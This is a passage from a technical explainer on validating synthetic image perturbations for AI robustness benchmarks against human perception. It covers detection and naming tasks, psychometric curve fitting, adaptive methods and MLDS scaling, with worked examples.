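# Validating synthetic sensor perturbations against human perception for robustness testing

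## What human checks can show, and what to ask observers

Robustness testing measures how much worse an AI system performs when its input degrades. Lenses blur and fog over, image sensors grow noisy in the dark, and depth cameras fail to measure some distances. Real recordings of these conditions are scarce and rarely come with a matching clean version, so researchers usually degrade clean recordings by computation. A *perturbation* is a deliberate, computed change to an image or sensor reading. Papers on benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare systems, often call it a corruption.

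A computed perturbation can have any strength, so researchers must choose one. If an image is so blurred that no person could name the object, a system's failure on it reveals little weakness. If simulated fog looks unlike anything a camera would record, success on it may not carry over to real fog. Researchers therefore show perturbed material to people, the *observers*, and use their judgements to set or check the strength. The methods come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to perception, and from television engineering, where panels of viewers have rated picture quality for decades.

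### How a robustness test works

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories, labels 90% of a set of clean photographs correctly. The tester blurs every photograph and runs the classifier again. A number called the *severity parameter* sets how strong the perturbation is; for blur, it might be the width of the smear in pixels. Most benchmarks use a few fixed settings of this parameter, called *severity levels* and numbered from 1 upwards. If the classifier scores 88% at level 1, 75% at level 3 and 40% at level 5, the result of the test is the drop from 90%.

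The historical model is ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They wrote code for 15 types of perturbation in four families: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 perturbed versions of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. For each type they add up a network's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

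Corruption Error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ of the tested network) ÷ (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ of AlexNet)

The headline score is the average over all 15 types. ResNet-50, a later network, made 23.9% errors on clean photographs against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its headline score was 76.7%, or about three quarters of AlexNet's errors. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error before comparing the networks, to count only the errors that the perturbations added, ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that the "superhuman" classifiers of the day were "decidedly subhuman" and that years of progress had barely changed robustness itself.

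The ImageNet-C paper explains its five levels by saying that real corruptions occur at varying intensities. That is a good reason for having several levels, but it does not explain why level 3 of fog is set where it is, or whether it matches level 3 of motion blur. The paper illustrates the range with a frog under increasing impulse noise (scattered pixels of coloured static) and describes the levels as running from "negligible to pulverizing". In software the levels are constants. YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, lists 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18 as the five strengths of Gaussian noise for 64-pixel images. The first two steps are 0.04 and the last two are 0.03, but these constants do not show whether the steps look equal to people.

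Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that severity levels did not match across corruption types. They divide by AlexNet's errors because, they note, fog often hides an object's class more than a change of brightness does. But this correction equalises difficulty for AlexNet and uses no human scores, so the formula cannot by itself justify the word "subhuman". People generally cope well with snow and blur, but researchers would need to measure how well they cope with the "pulverizing" end of this scale.

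In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compare two programs that offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, one from ImageNet-C and one from research on image quality, and the same level gives visibly different blur in each. When they measured the ImageNet-C family with standard formulas for image difference, they also found that the steps between levels were uneven and that, for some perturbations, the measured damage did not consistently rise with the level. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) note that a single setting can also have opposite effects on different pictures. Brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph and easier to see in a dark one.

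### Four claims that "validated by humans" can mean

Researchers who report that humans validated a set of perturbations may mean any of four things: (1) observers could see the perturbations, or could not see them; (2) observers could still recognise the content; (3) observers thought the result looked real; or (4) observers agreed that the severity levels are in the right order and match across perturbation types.

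Whether a perturbation should be visible depends on the purpose of the test. In a companion benchmark of short sequences with small changes from frame to frame, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the network ResNet-18 changed its top answer between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time when the scale changed. Such a flip is hardest to excuse if observers cannot tell the two frames apart. A stress test for bad weather, however, needs weather effects that observers can see.

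Recognisability matters because benchmarks reuse the clean photograph's label for the perturbed one, and that label is fair only if the perturbed image still contains enough information to support it. Realism affects whether results will carry over to the conditions the system will meet in use. Order and comparability matter when a benchmark averages scores over severity levels and perturbation types, as ImageNet-C does, because the average is interpretable only if a step on one severity scale bears some relation to a step on another.

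A single photograph can show how the four differ. Suppose it shows a cyclist on a country road, 90 metres from the camera. If we add a little coloured static, the perturbation is visible and few people would take the result for an ordinary photograph, but the content survives because almost anyone will still say "cyclist".

In the fog formula that *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) uses for its benchmark, the light reaching the camera from an object shrinks by a factor of 20 each time the distance grows by the visibility range. That range is set to 45, assumed here to be in metres. At 90 metres, the cyclist keeps 1/400 of the original contrast, which is less than one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Real fog can be this dense, so the picture could look entirely real with almost nothing left of the cyclist for a person or a machine to find.

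If every pixel is instead made one step brighter, the picture stays realistic and recognisable, but the perturbation is probably invisible. Observers could correctly sort five strengths of static by severity even if all five look fake, and they could sort five strengths of fog just as well. Both series would pass a check of order, yet level 3 of the static might leave the cyclist in plain view while level 3 of the fog hides him.

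Observers can judge whether an image looks real, but not whether its degradation has a real cause. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that bit errors can cause impulse noise, so a faulty camera might produce static that observers would call fake. Becker and colleagues make a related distinction by recording a degradation's cause, appearance, measured strength and effect on the machine separately.

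### Tasks for visibility, content and realism

Each claim needs its own task, with its own instruction and its own score for pure guessing. The instructions in this table are illustrations.

| Claim | Task | Instruction | Result of pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible or invisible | Yes/no detection | "Do you see noise in this picture?" | No fixed rate; it follows the observer's habit of saying yes |
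| Visible or invisible | Two-alternative detection | "Which of these two pictures contains noise?" | 50% correct |
| Content recognisable | Forced-choice naming | "Which of these 16 words names the object?" | 6.25% correct |
| Looks real | Real-or-synthetic choice | "Did a camera record this fog, or did a computer add it?" | 50% correct if half the pictures are real |
| Levels in order | Category rating | "How disturbing is the damage in the second picture?" | No correct answer; random grades from 1 to 5 average 3 |
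| Levels in order and comparable | Paired comparison | "Which of these two pictures is more strongly degraded?" | 50% agreement with any given order |
| Steps of equal size | Triplet comparison | "Is the middle picture more like the left one or the right one?" | 50% for either answer |

Yes/no detection is the simplest task and the easiest to misread. An observer who says yes to everything "detects" every perturbed picture. The experimenter therefore has to mix in clean pictures and count the false alarms. Suppose one observer says yes to 90% of the noisy pictures and to 40% of the clean ones, while another says yes to 70% and 10%. The former looks sharper on the raw count. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, separates the ability to see from the willingness to say yes with the formula

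d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The observer with more hits gets a d′ of about 1.5 and the cautious one about 1.8, so the cautious one sees the noise better. A study that reports only the share of "yes" answers cannot tell the two apart.

Two-alternative detection removes most of this problem. The observer sees a clean picture and a perturbed one and says which is perturbed, so being inclined to say yes gives no advantage. Some observers favour the left picture or the one they saw last. Randomising the position and order of the pictures keeps this habit from being mistaken for an ability to detect the perturbation.

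Neither version of the task can establish that people would notice the perturbation in ordinary life. Observers who know there is noise will look for it, and a clean copy next to the noisy one makes it easier to find. Visibility also depends on the screen and the viewing distance. ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), the standard known as BT.500, defines a design viewing distance at which two neighbouring pixels are one arc-minute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart at the viewer's eye. For a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, this distance is 3.2 times the picture's height. An observer who sits twice as far away may well miss fine noise that is obvious up close. People cannot see depth readings directly, so the experimenter has to draw them as a picture in grey or colour, and the choice of colours can make a missing patch glaring or faint.

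The usual task for testing recognisability is forced-choice naming. Shen and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of noise, and the participant then picked one of 16 everyday categories. After tests to remove spammers and people who had misunderstood the task, 7,718 participants remained. They gave about 70,000 answers on perturbed photographs and 50,000 on the originals. The experimenter needs the answers on originals because people also misname clean pictures, and those errors are not due to the perturbation. Nobody saw the same photograph twice, in any version, so participants could not recognise a perturbed picture from memory.

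With sixteen choices, an observer guessing at random would be right 6.25% of the time, but unsure observers do not guess evenly. A grey smear on a road suggests "car" more than "bear", so the experimenter may conclude that the object is still recognisable after the perturbation when observers actually inferred it from the background. Wrong answers are also worth checking, because if half the panel's errors name the same category, some of its correct answers in that category are lucky guesses.

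The short viewing time and the short list of answers limit what naming scores can show. Shen and colleagues showed each picture for only 200 milliseconds to limit feedback processing in the brain and keep the comparison with networks fair. Their participants might have named more of the pictures with five seconds each, so a finding that people cannot recognise a picture depends on the viewing time. Shen and colleagues also translated the networks' 1,000 categories into the same 16 answers that participants had, which is sensible, but a person who can still tell a dog from a boat may no longer be able to identify the breed. Naming an object also doesn't prove that observers could still judge how far away it is or where its edges lie. If a system estimates distance or draws boxes around objects, its testers need observers to do a similar task.

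To test realism, the tester shows observers a mix of real fog photographs and synthetic ones and asks them to label each as real or synthetic. A score near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, suggests that they can't tell the difference, but bored observers also score about 50%. The mix therefore needs some obvious fakes, to show that the observers were paying attention and understood the task. Observers who expect fakes may also call real photographs synthetic, which moves the score towards 50% regardless of the quality of the synthetic fog. Reporting the error rates for real and synthetic images separately reveals this bias.

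A high score can also mislead. If the real and synthetic fog images come from different cameras, observers can tell them apart by sharpness or colour without attending to the fog. The task also covers only what people know how to look for. Most observers have seen plenty of fog, but few have seen the output of a failing depth sensor, so their sense of what such a failure should look like is unreliable.

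### Rating and comparing strength

Television engineers have the longest experience with questions of degree, such as the order and spacing of levels. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards, first issued BT.500 in 1974. BT.500 distinguishes quality tests, which measure how well a system performs under the best conditions, from impairment tests, which measure how well it performs as conditions worsen. Robustness testers mostly need impairment tests.

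A second standard, ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), known as P.910, lists several ways to collect the judgements. The ITU has since replaced it with a 2026 edition. A guide by Fora Soft, a video-software company, summarises the methods. In *absolute category rating*, the viewer grades a single clip from 5 (excellent) to 1 (bad). In *degradation category rating*, the viewer sees the original and then the processed copy, and grades the damage from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying). *Comparison category rating* runs from −3 to +3, so viewers can rate a copy as better than the original. The same methods work for still pictures.

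Degradation rating suits perturbations best, since the tester always has the clean original to show. However, its scale combines whether viewers see the degradation with how much it bothers them. Grade 4, which Fora Soft describes as "perceptible, but not annoying", differs from grade 5 only in that the viewer notices something, while the lower grades measure annoyance. An average of 3.5 therefore doesn't show how many observers saw nothing.

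BT.500 lays down the rest of the procedure in some detail. The observers first see training examples that cover the kinds and the range of damage to come, on pictures that do not appear in the test proper. A session lasts half an hour at most. It opens with about five presentations whose grades the experimenter throws away, because people need a little time to settle on a standard, and the rest follow in random order. At least 15 observers take part unless the chosen method specifies otherwise; with fewer, the ITU wants the experimenter to call the study "informal". The report gives the average grade for each condition with a 95% confidence interval of

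average ± 1.96 × S ÷ √N

where S is the standard deviation of the grades and N the number of observers. With 15 observers and a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval is about 0.4 of a grade either way, so two neighbouring severity levels can easily overlap. Fora Soft reports from P.910 that absolute rating with 24 people seldom resolves differences under about half a grade, and adds that viewers' liking for the content leaks into the grades.

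The best-known bias is that people stretch the grading scale to fit the range of quality they see. A panel shown only levels 1 to 3 of a blur gives level 3 low grades because it is the worst level shown, but grades it higher if the same session includes level 5. BT.500 therefore recommends showing the full range in every session, or at least a few extreme examples as anchors, and warns against treating grades from most of these methods as absolute. A researcher who keeps everything graded above 3 cannot expect that cutoff to mean the same in another laboratory with another set of perturbations.

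Grades also have no chance rate that would expose careless answers. A panel that pressed buttons at random would average 3 and make every perturbation look moderate. Repeating pictures helps, because an attentive observer will grade the same picture about the same way twice. But even careful grades don't reliably show whether a perturbation hides content. The ITU designed these scales to predict viewers' reactions to a television service, and viewers can be annoyed by a faint flicker that hides nothing and untroubled by a smooth blur that removes the lettering from a road sign.

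In a paired comparison, the observer sees two pictures and says which is more strongly degraded, so no rating scale is needed. This judgement is easy, and the range of degradation shown in the session distorts it less than it distorts ratings. However, the method can require many trials. For each photograph, the five levels of one perturbation make 10 pairs, and all 75 settings of ImageNet-C would make 2,775.

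When observers compare two levels of the same type of perturbation, they usually order them as expected. If the levels are far apart, everyone agrees, so the answers establish the order but not how different the levels look. Triplets help estimate that difference. If observers see levels 2, 3 and 4 side by side and most find level 3 closer to level 2, the step from 3 to 4 looks larger than the step from 2 to 3. The next section covers methods for turning such answers into a scale with equal-looking steps. With any method, the comparisons only place the pictures relative to each other, so they can't show whether the perturbations are all barely visible or all distort the pictures far beyond recognition.

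Comparing different types of perturbation, such as blur and static, is harder, but benchmark designers need these comparisons most. Observers have to weigh lost detail against added clutter, and different people will weigh them differently. One may judge by ugliness and another by how hard the object is to make out. Asking "In which picture is the object harder to recognise?" narrows the choice, but it measures difficulty instead of visible strength.

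Even a perfect match to human perception would not show how a perturbation affects networks. Shen and colleagues found that several kinds of noise affected people in much the same way, while the networks reacted to them differently. That difference is the result of interest for researchers comparing people with networks, but it means benchmark designers can't assume that perturbations equally strong for people will be equally difficult for networks.

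### Words that carry the experimenter's own standard

Some instructions tell observers to make a judgment without giving the criterion. To check their choice of corruption strengths, Oei and colleagues asked participants which of three corrupted versions of a picture looked most like a "reasonably" corrupted one. They explained that the damage should be clearly visible and enough to cause a distribution shift, but not so strong that the scene became implausible or too different from the original.

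This combines at least three of the claims in one click. A participant who picks the middle version may have rejected the weakest as too faint and the strongest as either unrecognisable or fake, and the data do not show which. No observer can judge *distribution shift* from the picture alone, because it is a mismatch between the pictures a system meets and the pictures it learned from. Participants can also work out what the experimenter wants. If they are told to avoid both too little and too much, and are offered three strengths, many people would choose the middle one without thinking much about the picture.

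"Realistic" has the same weakness in a milder form. One observer may take it to mean that such fog occurs in nature, another that the picture resembles fog in films, and a third that the picture has no visible editing marks. The experimenter then counts all three as the same "yes". Examples shown in training can make the panel more consistent, but if the experimenter chooses pictures that he finds realistic, high agreement afterwards shows that the panel learned his standard and is much weaker evidence that the standard is right. BT.500 excludes people from the panel who had a direct hand in developing the system under test, but the instructions can still pass the developer's opinion on to the panel.

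The remedy is to ask about one property at a time, in words that observers can apply to the picture. "Which picture contains noise?" and "Which of these words names the object?" have correct answers that the experimenter knows beforehand, so the panel can be wrong. "Did a camera record this fog?" also has a known correct answer, provided that some of the pictures are real. "Is this reasonable?" has no correct answer known beforehand, so answers can only be scored by whether they agree with the experimenter's own choice. If a study still needs such a judgement, for instance to pick the one strength that a benchmark has room for, its readers need the exact wording of the question and the examples used to train the panel, because these define what the panel was judging.

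## Turning answers into thresholds and severity scales

A naming or detection experiment gives the percentage of correct answers at each perturbation strength. Testers usually want to turn these percentages into a threshold, the strength at which people can no longer do the task reliably, or into a set of strengths that look evenly spaced. Both require fitting a curve to the answers, and a careless fit can put a threshold in the wrong place even if every observer did the task well.

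### The psychometric function

The *psychometric function* relates the strength of a stimulus to the probability of a given response, such as a correct answer. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write it as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

where x is the severity parameter. The guess rate γ is the score an observer would get with no useful information, so in a forced choice it is one divided by the number of options. The lapse rate λ covers mistakes that have nothing to do with the stimulus, such as pressing the wrong key, and it keeps even the best performance a little below 100%. F is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that describes perception itself. Its location is the strength around which performance changes, and its slope is how abruptly it changes.

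In a detection task F rises with strength, because strong noise is easier to see, while in a naming task it falls. Suppose observers name blurred objects by choosing among 16 words, so that γ = 1/16 = 0.0625, and suppose λ = 0.03. Let F be a falling logistic curve with its midpoint at a blur of 6 pixels and a scale of 1 pixel (a smaller scale would make it steeper):

F(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(x − 6))

These observers name about 97% of the sharp pictures correctly and 52% of those with 6 pixels of blur. Once the blur has wiped everything out, they are down to the guess rate. The *recognition threshold* is the strength at which accuracy falls to a stated rate. For a rate of 75%,

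F = (0.75 − 0.0625) ÷ (1 − 0.0625 − 0.03) = 0.758

and the curve has that height at x = 6 + ln(0.242 ÷ 0.758), or about 4.9 pixels. The rate is a convention, but it matters. At 50% correct the same curve gives 6.1 pixels, so a recognition threshold means little unless the paper also gives the rate.

Ignoring lapses can make the estimated threshold too high or too low. Keeping the same F but setting λ to zero raises the threshold from 4.9 to 5.0 pixels. But in practice the experimenter has to estimate F from the answers, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the collected answers most probable. Suppose there are 40 answers at each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels, and the scores fall exactly on the true curve. At 1 pixel the observers score 96%. With λ = 0 the curve has to rise to 100%, so it can pass near that score only if it is shallower. The best fit then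 has its midpoint at 5.8 pixels and a scale of 1.2, which puts the 75% threshold at 4.6 pixels instead of 4.9.

A single lapse can distort the fit even more. In an example from Wichmann and Hill, an observer gets the first 49 trials right at the strongest level, then blinks and gets the fiftieth wrong. With the lapse rate λ fixed at zero, that mistake cuts the slope of the fitted curve from 1.05 to 0.56. If λ is free to vary, the slope is 1.06. They advise letting λ vary between 0 and 0.06, because trained observers in their laboratory lapse on up to 5% of trials, and a higher rate usually means something went wrong with the experiment.

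Collecting more trials shrinks the margin of error but doesn't reduce the error from ignoring lapses. In the blur example, 200 answers give a threshold with a margin of about 0.6 pixels either way, so a lapse error of 0.2 pixels is small by comparison. With 2,000 answers, the margin falls to about 0.2 pixels, the same size as the lapse error. Wichmann and Hill found the same problem in simulations with 960 trials, where the true value often lay outside the 95% interval.

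The guess rate needs similar care, because uneven guessing can raise it well above 1/16. Treutwein and Strasburger (1999), in *Fitting the psychometric function*, warn that experimenters often use unchecked default values for the parameters they do not estimate, which can bias the threshold by an unknown amount.

### Placing the trials

The simplest plan is the *method of constant stimuli*. The experimenter chooses a few strengths in advance and shows each equally often, in random order. This gives the whole curve, including its slope, but takes many trials. Aguilar, Maertens and Vincent (2026), in *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise*, say one reliable discrimination threshold takes 100 to 150 trials. Wichmann and Hill found that 120 were too few for some choices of strengths. The method also wastes trials if the experimenter misjudges the range. In the example, blurs of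 1, 2 and 3 pixels would give scores of 96%, 95% and 93%, all too high to show where accuracy reaches 75%.

A *staircase* searches for the threshold during the session. One common rule raises the blur after two correct answers in a row and lowers it after every mistake. The blur then hovers around the level where the observer has a 50% chance of answering correctly twice in a row. If p is the chance of one correct answer, then p² = 0.5, so p is about 71%. Requiring three correct answers in a row moves the target to 79%. The experimenter averages the strengths at which the staircase changed direction to estimate the threshold. A few dozen trials may be enough, but nearly all of them lie close to one point on the curve, so they provide little information about its slope. Large steps make the estimate coarse, while small steps take more trials to reach the threshold. Observers may also notice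 that the pictures get harder when they do well, so experimenters often run two staircases at once and switch between them at random.

Bayesian methods use all the earlier answers to choose the next strength. QUEST, the best known, starts with a probability for every possible location of the curve. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that an observer with that curve would have given that answer, and tests near the most likely threshold. Suppose only two midpoints are possible, 4 and 6 pixels, and they are equally likely. An observer with a midpoint of 6 correctly names a picture with 5 pixels of blur 73% of the time, and one with a midpoint of 4 only 31% of the time. One correct answer at this blur raises the probability of the 6-pixel midpoint from 50% to 70%, and a second raises it to 85%.

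This efficiency depends on assumptions about the rest of the curve. When the observer in this example slips on an easy picture with 2 pixels of blur, the odds shift towards the lower midpoint by a factor of 6.6 if the method assumes no lapses, and by a factor of 3.0 if it assumes a 3% lapse rate. The method also needs a slope before there are data to estimate one, and Treutwein and Strasburger note that the value researchers use often has no justification.

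Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams, in *Learning to Observe*, used QUEST to find how far they could brighten or darken one object in a photograph before people noticed. They divided 120 observers into 20 groups, and each group saw 15 of the 300 photographs. On each trial, an observer saw the original next to the altered version for five seconds and had to pick the original. QUEST then chose the next change in exposure. Each photograph took 20 trials, so each observer completed 300 trials for one kind of perturbation. They fitted separate curves for brightening and darkening, because a single rising or falling curve cannot describe a parameter with a harmless value in the middle. Their formula had no lapse term, which is risky with only 20 trials. They also showed observers an outline of the altered object, so their thresholds apply to people who know where to look.

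Adaptive methods suit detection better than naming. Each naming trial needs a new photograph, and some objects stay recognizable under far more blur than others. An adaptive staircase may therefore raise the blur because two pictures happened to be easy, even if the observer is already near their limit. The method of constant stimuli avoids this problem if the experimenter assigns photographs to blur levels at random.

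### Checking the curve

Software will fit a curve to any set of answers, so the experimenter still has to ask whether the curve describes them. The usual measure is the *deviance*,

D = 2 Σ n [ y ln(y ÷ p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y) ÷ (1 − p)) ]

where n is the number of trials at a given strength, y the observed proportion correct and p the proportion that the curve predicts. The sum runs over all the strengths. A curve that passes through every point has a deviance of zero. If the blur curve predicts 73% at 5 pixels and the observers score 60% on 40 trials, that point alone adds about 3.

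Many researchers judge whether a deviance is too large by comparing it with the chi-squared distribution. Wichmann and Hill show that this test can be badly wrong for small experiments. In one of their simulations, with two trials at each of 60 strengths, it rejected 31% of good fits instead of the intended 5% or so. Adaptive methods produce a similar spread of trials. Wichmann and Hill recommend simulating 10,000 experiments from the fitted curve, with the same strengths and numbers of trials, and checking whether the real deviance lies within the range of the simulated ones.

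A curve can fit badly even when its total deviance is acceptable. One of Wichmann and Hill's data sets had an unremarkable deviance, but the points lay mostly on one side of the curve where predicted scores were low and mostly on the other side where they were high, which meant that the curve had the wrong shape. In another data set, the early points fell below the curve and the later ones above it because the observer had improved with practice. A suspiciously small deviance is also a warning, since somebody may have removed inconvenient points before fitting.

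Wichmann and Hill use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of the threshold in *The Psychometric Function II*. The computer generates artificial answers from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to them and records its threshold. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded thresholds gives the interval. These artificial answers all come from one curve, so the interval leaves out differences between people. Dolhasz and colleagues instead resampled their observers' individual thresholds, 1,000 times for each photograph, so their intervals include those differences. Both kinds of interval are useless if the curve has the wrong shape, so the fit has to be checked first.

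### Separating sensitivity from the habit of saying yes

In a yes/no task, the bottom of the curve is the observer's false-alarm rate. Suppose two observers see some faint static equally well, with a d′ of 1, but the first says yes to 10% of clean pictures and the second to 40%. The equation for d′ implies that the first will say yes to 39% of the noisy pictures and the second to 77%. If the experimenter sets the *detection threshold* at 50% "yes", the static counts as invisible for the first observer and visible for the second. If d′ also grows in proportion to the strength of the static, their thresholds will differ by a factor of five.

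It is safer to define the threshold by a fixed d′, usually 1. The willingness to say yes then has a measure of its own, the criterion

c = −½ [ z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate) ]

which is about 0.8 for the cautious observer and −0.25 for the eager one. Reporting both numbers lets readers see whether a change of instructions made people more sensitive or only more talkative.

In a two-alternative task the observer compares two noisy impressions, and their difference varies √2 times as much as either alone. The proportion correct is therefore

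P = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below the given value. A d′ of 1 gives 76% correct. This is why 75%, the rate that Dolhasz and colleagues used, is a reasonable threshold for two alternatives. The same percentage demands more in other tasks. An observer with a d′ of 1 and no leaning either way gets only 69% right in a yes/no task. In 16-way naming without lapses, 75% correct requires F to be 0.73, against 0.50 with two alternatives. Two studies that both report "75% thresholds" may therefore have asked quite different amounts of their observers.

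### Counting noticeable steps

A threshold gives one point on the severity axis, but a benchmark with five levels needs sensible spacing between them. The oldest approach uses the *just noticeable difference* (JND), the smallest change in strength that observers can tell apart at a stated rate. The experimenter measures one JND up from the clean picture, then another from that point, and so on.

Isoranta, Blåsten and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical framework for perception-driven parameter choice in image denoising*, applied the idea to a program that smooths away noise. The program's one parameter covers several orders of magnitude, so equal steps would not work. They first generated images so finely spaced that neighbours scored at least 0.990 on HaarPSI, a formula for image similarity on which identical images score 1. People then saw pairs of nearby images and said whether the noise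 was the same or different. Isoranta and colleagues defined the JND as the similarity at which half the answers were "same". This was 0.984 for one photograph, where 15 of the 23 levels were enough to cover the range, and 0.956 for another, where 8 of 22 were enough. The JND from one photograph would have been wrong for the other, and Isoranta and colleagues conclude that no general value exists.

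For the third photograph, the fitted curve never rose above 50% "same", so the researchers could not define a JND and kept all 32 levels. None of the three curves reached 75%, even for the most similar pairs. A habit of answering "different" explains this better than the small sample they blamed, since a small sample scatters points upwards as well as downwards. They also noticed that people seemed to enjoy finding differences. Pairs of identical images would have shown how often people reported a difference that was not there, but the researchers left them out because they saw no additional value in them. They also fitted cubic polynomials, which can reverse direction or leave the range from 0 to 100%. The method is sound in principle, but the exact numbers of levels deserve little weight.

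Even with perfectly measured JNDs, we can't tell whether a step is hard to notice because the two pictures look nearly alike or because the observer's impression of strong stimuli varies more from moment to moment. Aguilar and colleagues work through a simple case in which perceived strength grows as physical strength to the power α, and its random variation is a fraction g of perceived strength. The JND is then a fraction g ÷ α of the physical strength. An observer with α = 1 and g = 0.10 has JNDs of 10%, and so does one with α = 0.5 and g = 0.05. Counting JNDs would give both observers the same scale, even though doubling the physical strength doubles the perceived strength for the first and raises it by only 41% for the second.

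### Scales from paired and triplet comparisons

Paired comparisons can also give a scale. Thurstone's model, from 1927, assumes that each picture has a typical perceived strength S and that the impression varies around it from one viewing to the next. With that variation as the unit, the chance that picture A looks more degraded than picture B is

P = Φ((S_A − S_B) ÷ √2)

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B)), and usually gives very similar results in different units. Suppose 76% of answers rank level 2 above level 1, and 76% rank level 3 above level 2. Thurstone's model puts adjacent levels one unit apart and predicts that 92% of answers will rank level 3 above level 1, while Bradley–Terry predicts 91%. If the observed figure is 80%, the levels do not fit on a single scale, perhaps because observers are judging by different features.

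Both models estimate the distance between stimuli from how much people disagree about their order, so a unanimous ranking makes the estimated distance infinite. *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, a paper on scaling methods, notes that Thurstone's model can only estimate distances between stimuli that people sometimes confuse, and that it needs many repetitions to do so. The levels of a robustness benchmark are usually too far apart for people to confuse them. Adding intermediate levels would help, but people would have to compare many more pairs.

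*Maximum likelihood difference scaling* (MLDS) works with differences that everyone can see. Knoblauch and Maloney, in *MLDS*, describe software for it in which observers compare two clearly visible differences and choose the larger. With a triplet of levels, the choice is between the lower and the upper step. If the perceived strengths are Ψ₁, Ψ₂ and Ψ₃, the chance of answering "upper" is

P = Φ( [(Ψ₃ − Ψ₂) − (Ψ₂ − Ψ₁)] ÷ σ )

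where σ is the random variation in the judgement. The software looks for the values of Ψ and σ that make all the answers together most probable, with the weakest level fixed at 0 and the strongest at 1.

Ten levels make 120 different triplets. Aguilar and colleagues repeat each one ten times, and a new observer needs about two one-hour sessions to complete the 1,200 trials. A clean picture and five severity levels make 20 triplets, or 200 trials with the same repetition. In simulations where they knew the true scale, MLDS told apart observers whose JNDs were identical. Its typical error was at most about 6% of the range when perceived strength grew in proportion to physical strength or more slowly, even with large random variation. It did worse when perceived strength grew at an increasing rate and the variation grew with it. In the worst case, the error was 16% and the estimated scale fell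 below zero at the weak end.

Those simulated observers judged exactly as the model assumes, but real observers may not. Some may choose whichever pair contains the strongest picture. Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, suggest that a large difference may also look smaller than the sum of the small steps within it. Standard MLDS cannot represent this, so they built a version that can. Knoblauch and Maloney propose testing whether an observer's answers are consistent with a single scale, which can catch some of these problems.

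### Re-spacing five levels of noise

Suppose a benchmark adds static to a picture whose brightness ranges from 0 to 1. The static has a variance of 0.002 at level 1, and the variance rises by 0.002 at each further level. Observers judge triplets made from the clean picture and its five noisy versions, and MLDS gives the values in the third column below, which are invented for this example.

| Level | Original variance | Perceived strength | Step from the level below | Re-spaced variance |
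|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.0036 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.0064 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.0100 |

The first step looks four times as large as the last. If σ is 0.2, observers shown the triplet of clean, level 1 and level 2 will judge the step from clean to level 1 to be the larger about 91% of the time. For levels 3, 4 and 5, their answers will split 52 to 48.

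To even out the steps, the experimenter needs the variances at which perceived strength is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The values in the table follow the curve √(variance ÷ 0.010), so a perceived strength of 0.2 requires a variance of 0.2² × 0.010 = 0.0004, and the other new levels are calculated the same way. A straight line between the clean picture and the old level 1 would have given a variance of about 0.0009, which has a perceived strength of 0.3 on this curve. Extra levels are therefore worth measuring wherever the scale bends sharply. A second session can check the new spacing. If the steps are even, answers to every triplet of neighbouring levels should split about 50 to 50. Scores on the re-spaced benchmark will not be comparable with scores on the old one.

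The new variances correspond to standard deviations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, which are equal steps again. The unevenness in this example came entirely from describing the noise by its variance. Real data show a similar bend. *RAID-Database* (Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues, 2024) measured MLDS scales for rotation, sideways shifts, enlargement and Gaussian noise on 24 photographs, with nine equal steps of each. Perceived strength rose almost in a straight line for the three geometric changes but levelled off for noise. The study also spaced the noise by variance, so the first level had about a third of the standard deviation of the strongest. Plotting the same answers against standard deviation would probably remove some of the levelling off. Whether parameter steps are equal thus depends partly on which parameter the programmer chose.

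### When two perturbations can share a scale

If an experimenter runs MLDS separately for noise and for blur, both scales will go from 0 to 1. The strongest level in each experiment gets a 1, even if it is barely visible. Observers never compared noise with blur, so level 3 may be at 0.6 on both scales and still look far worse on one of them.

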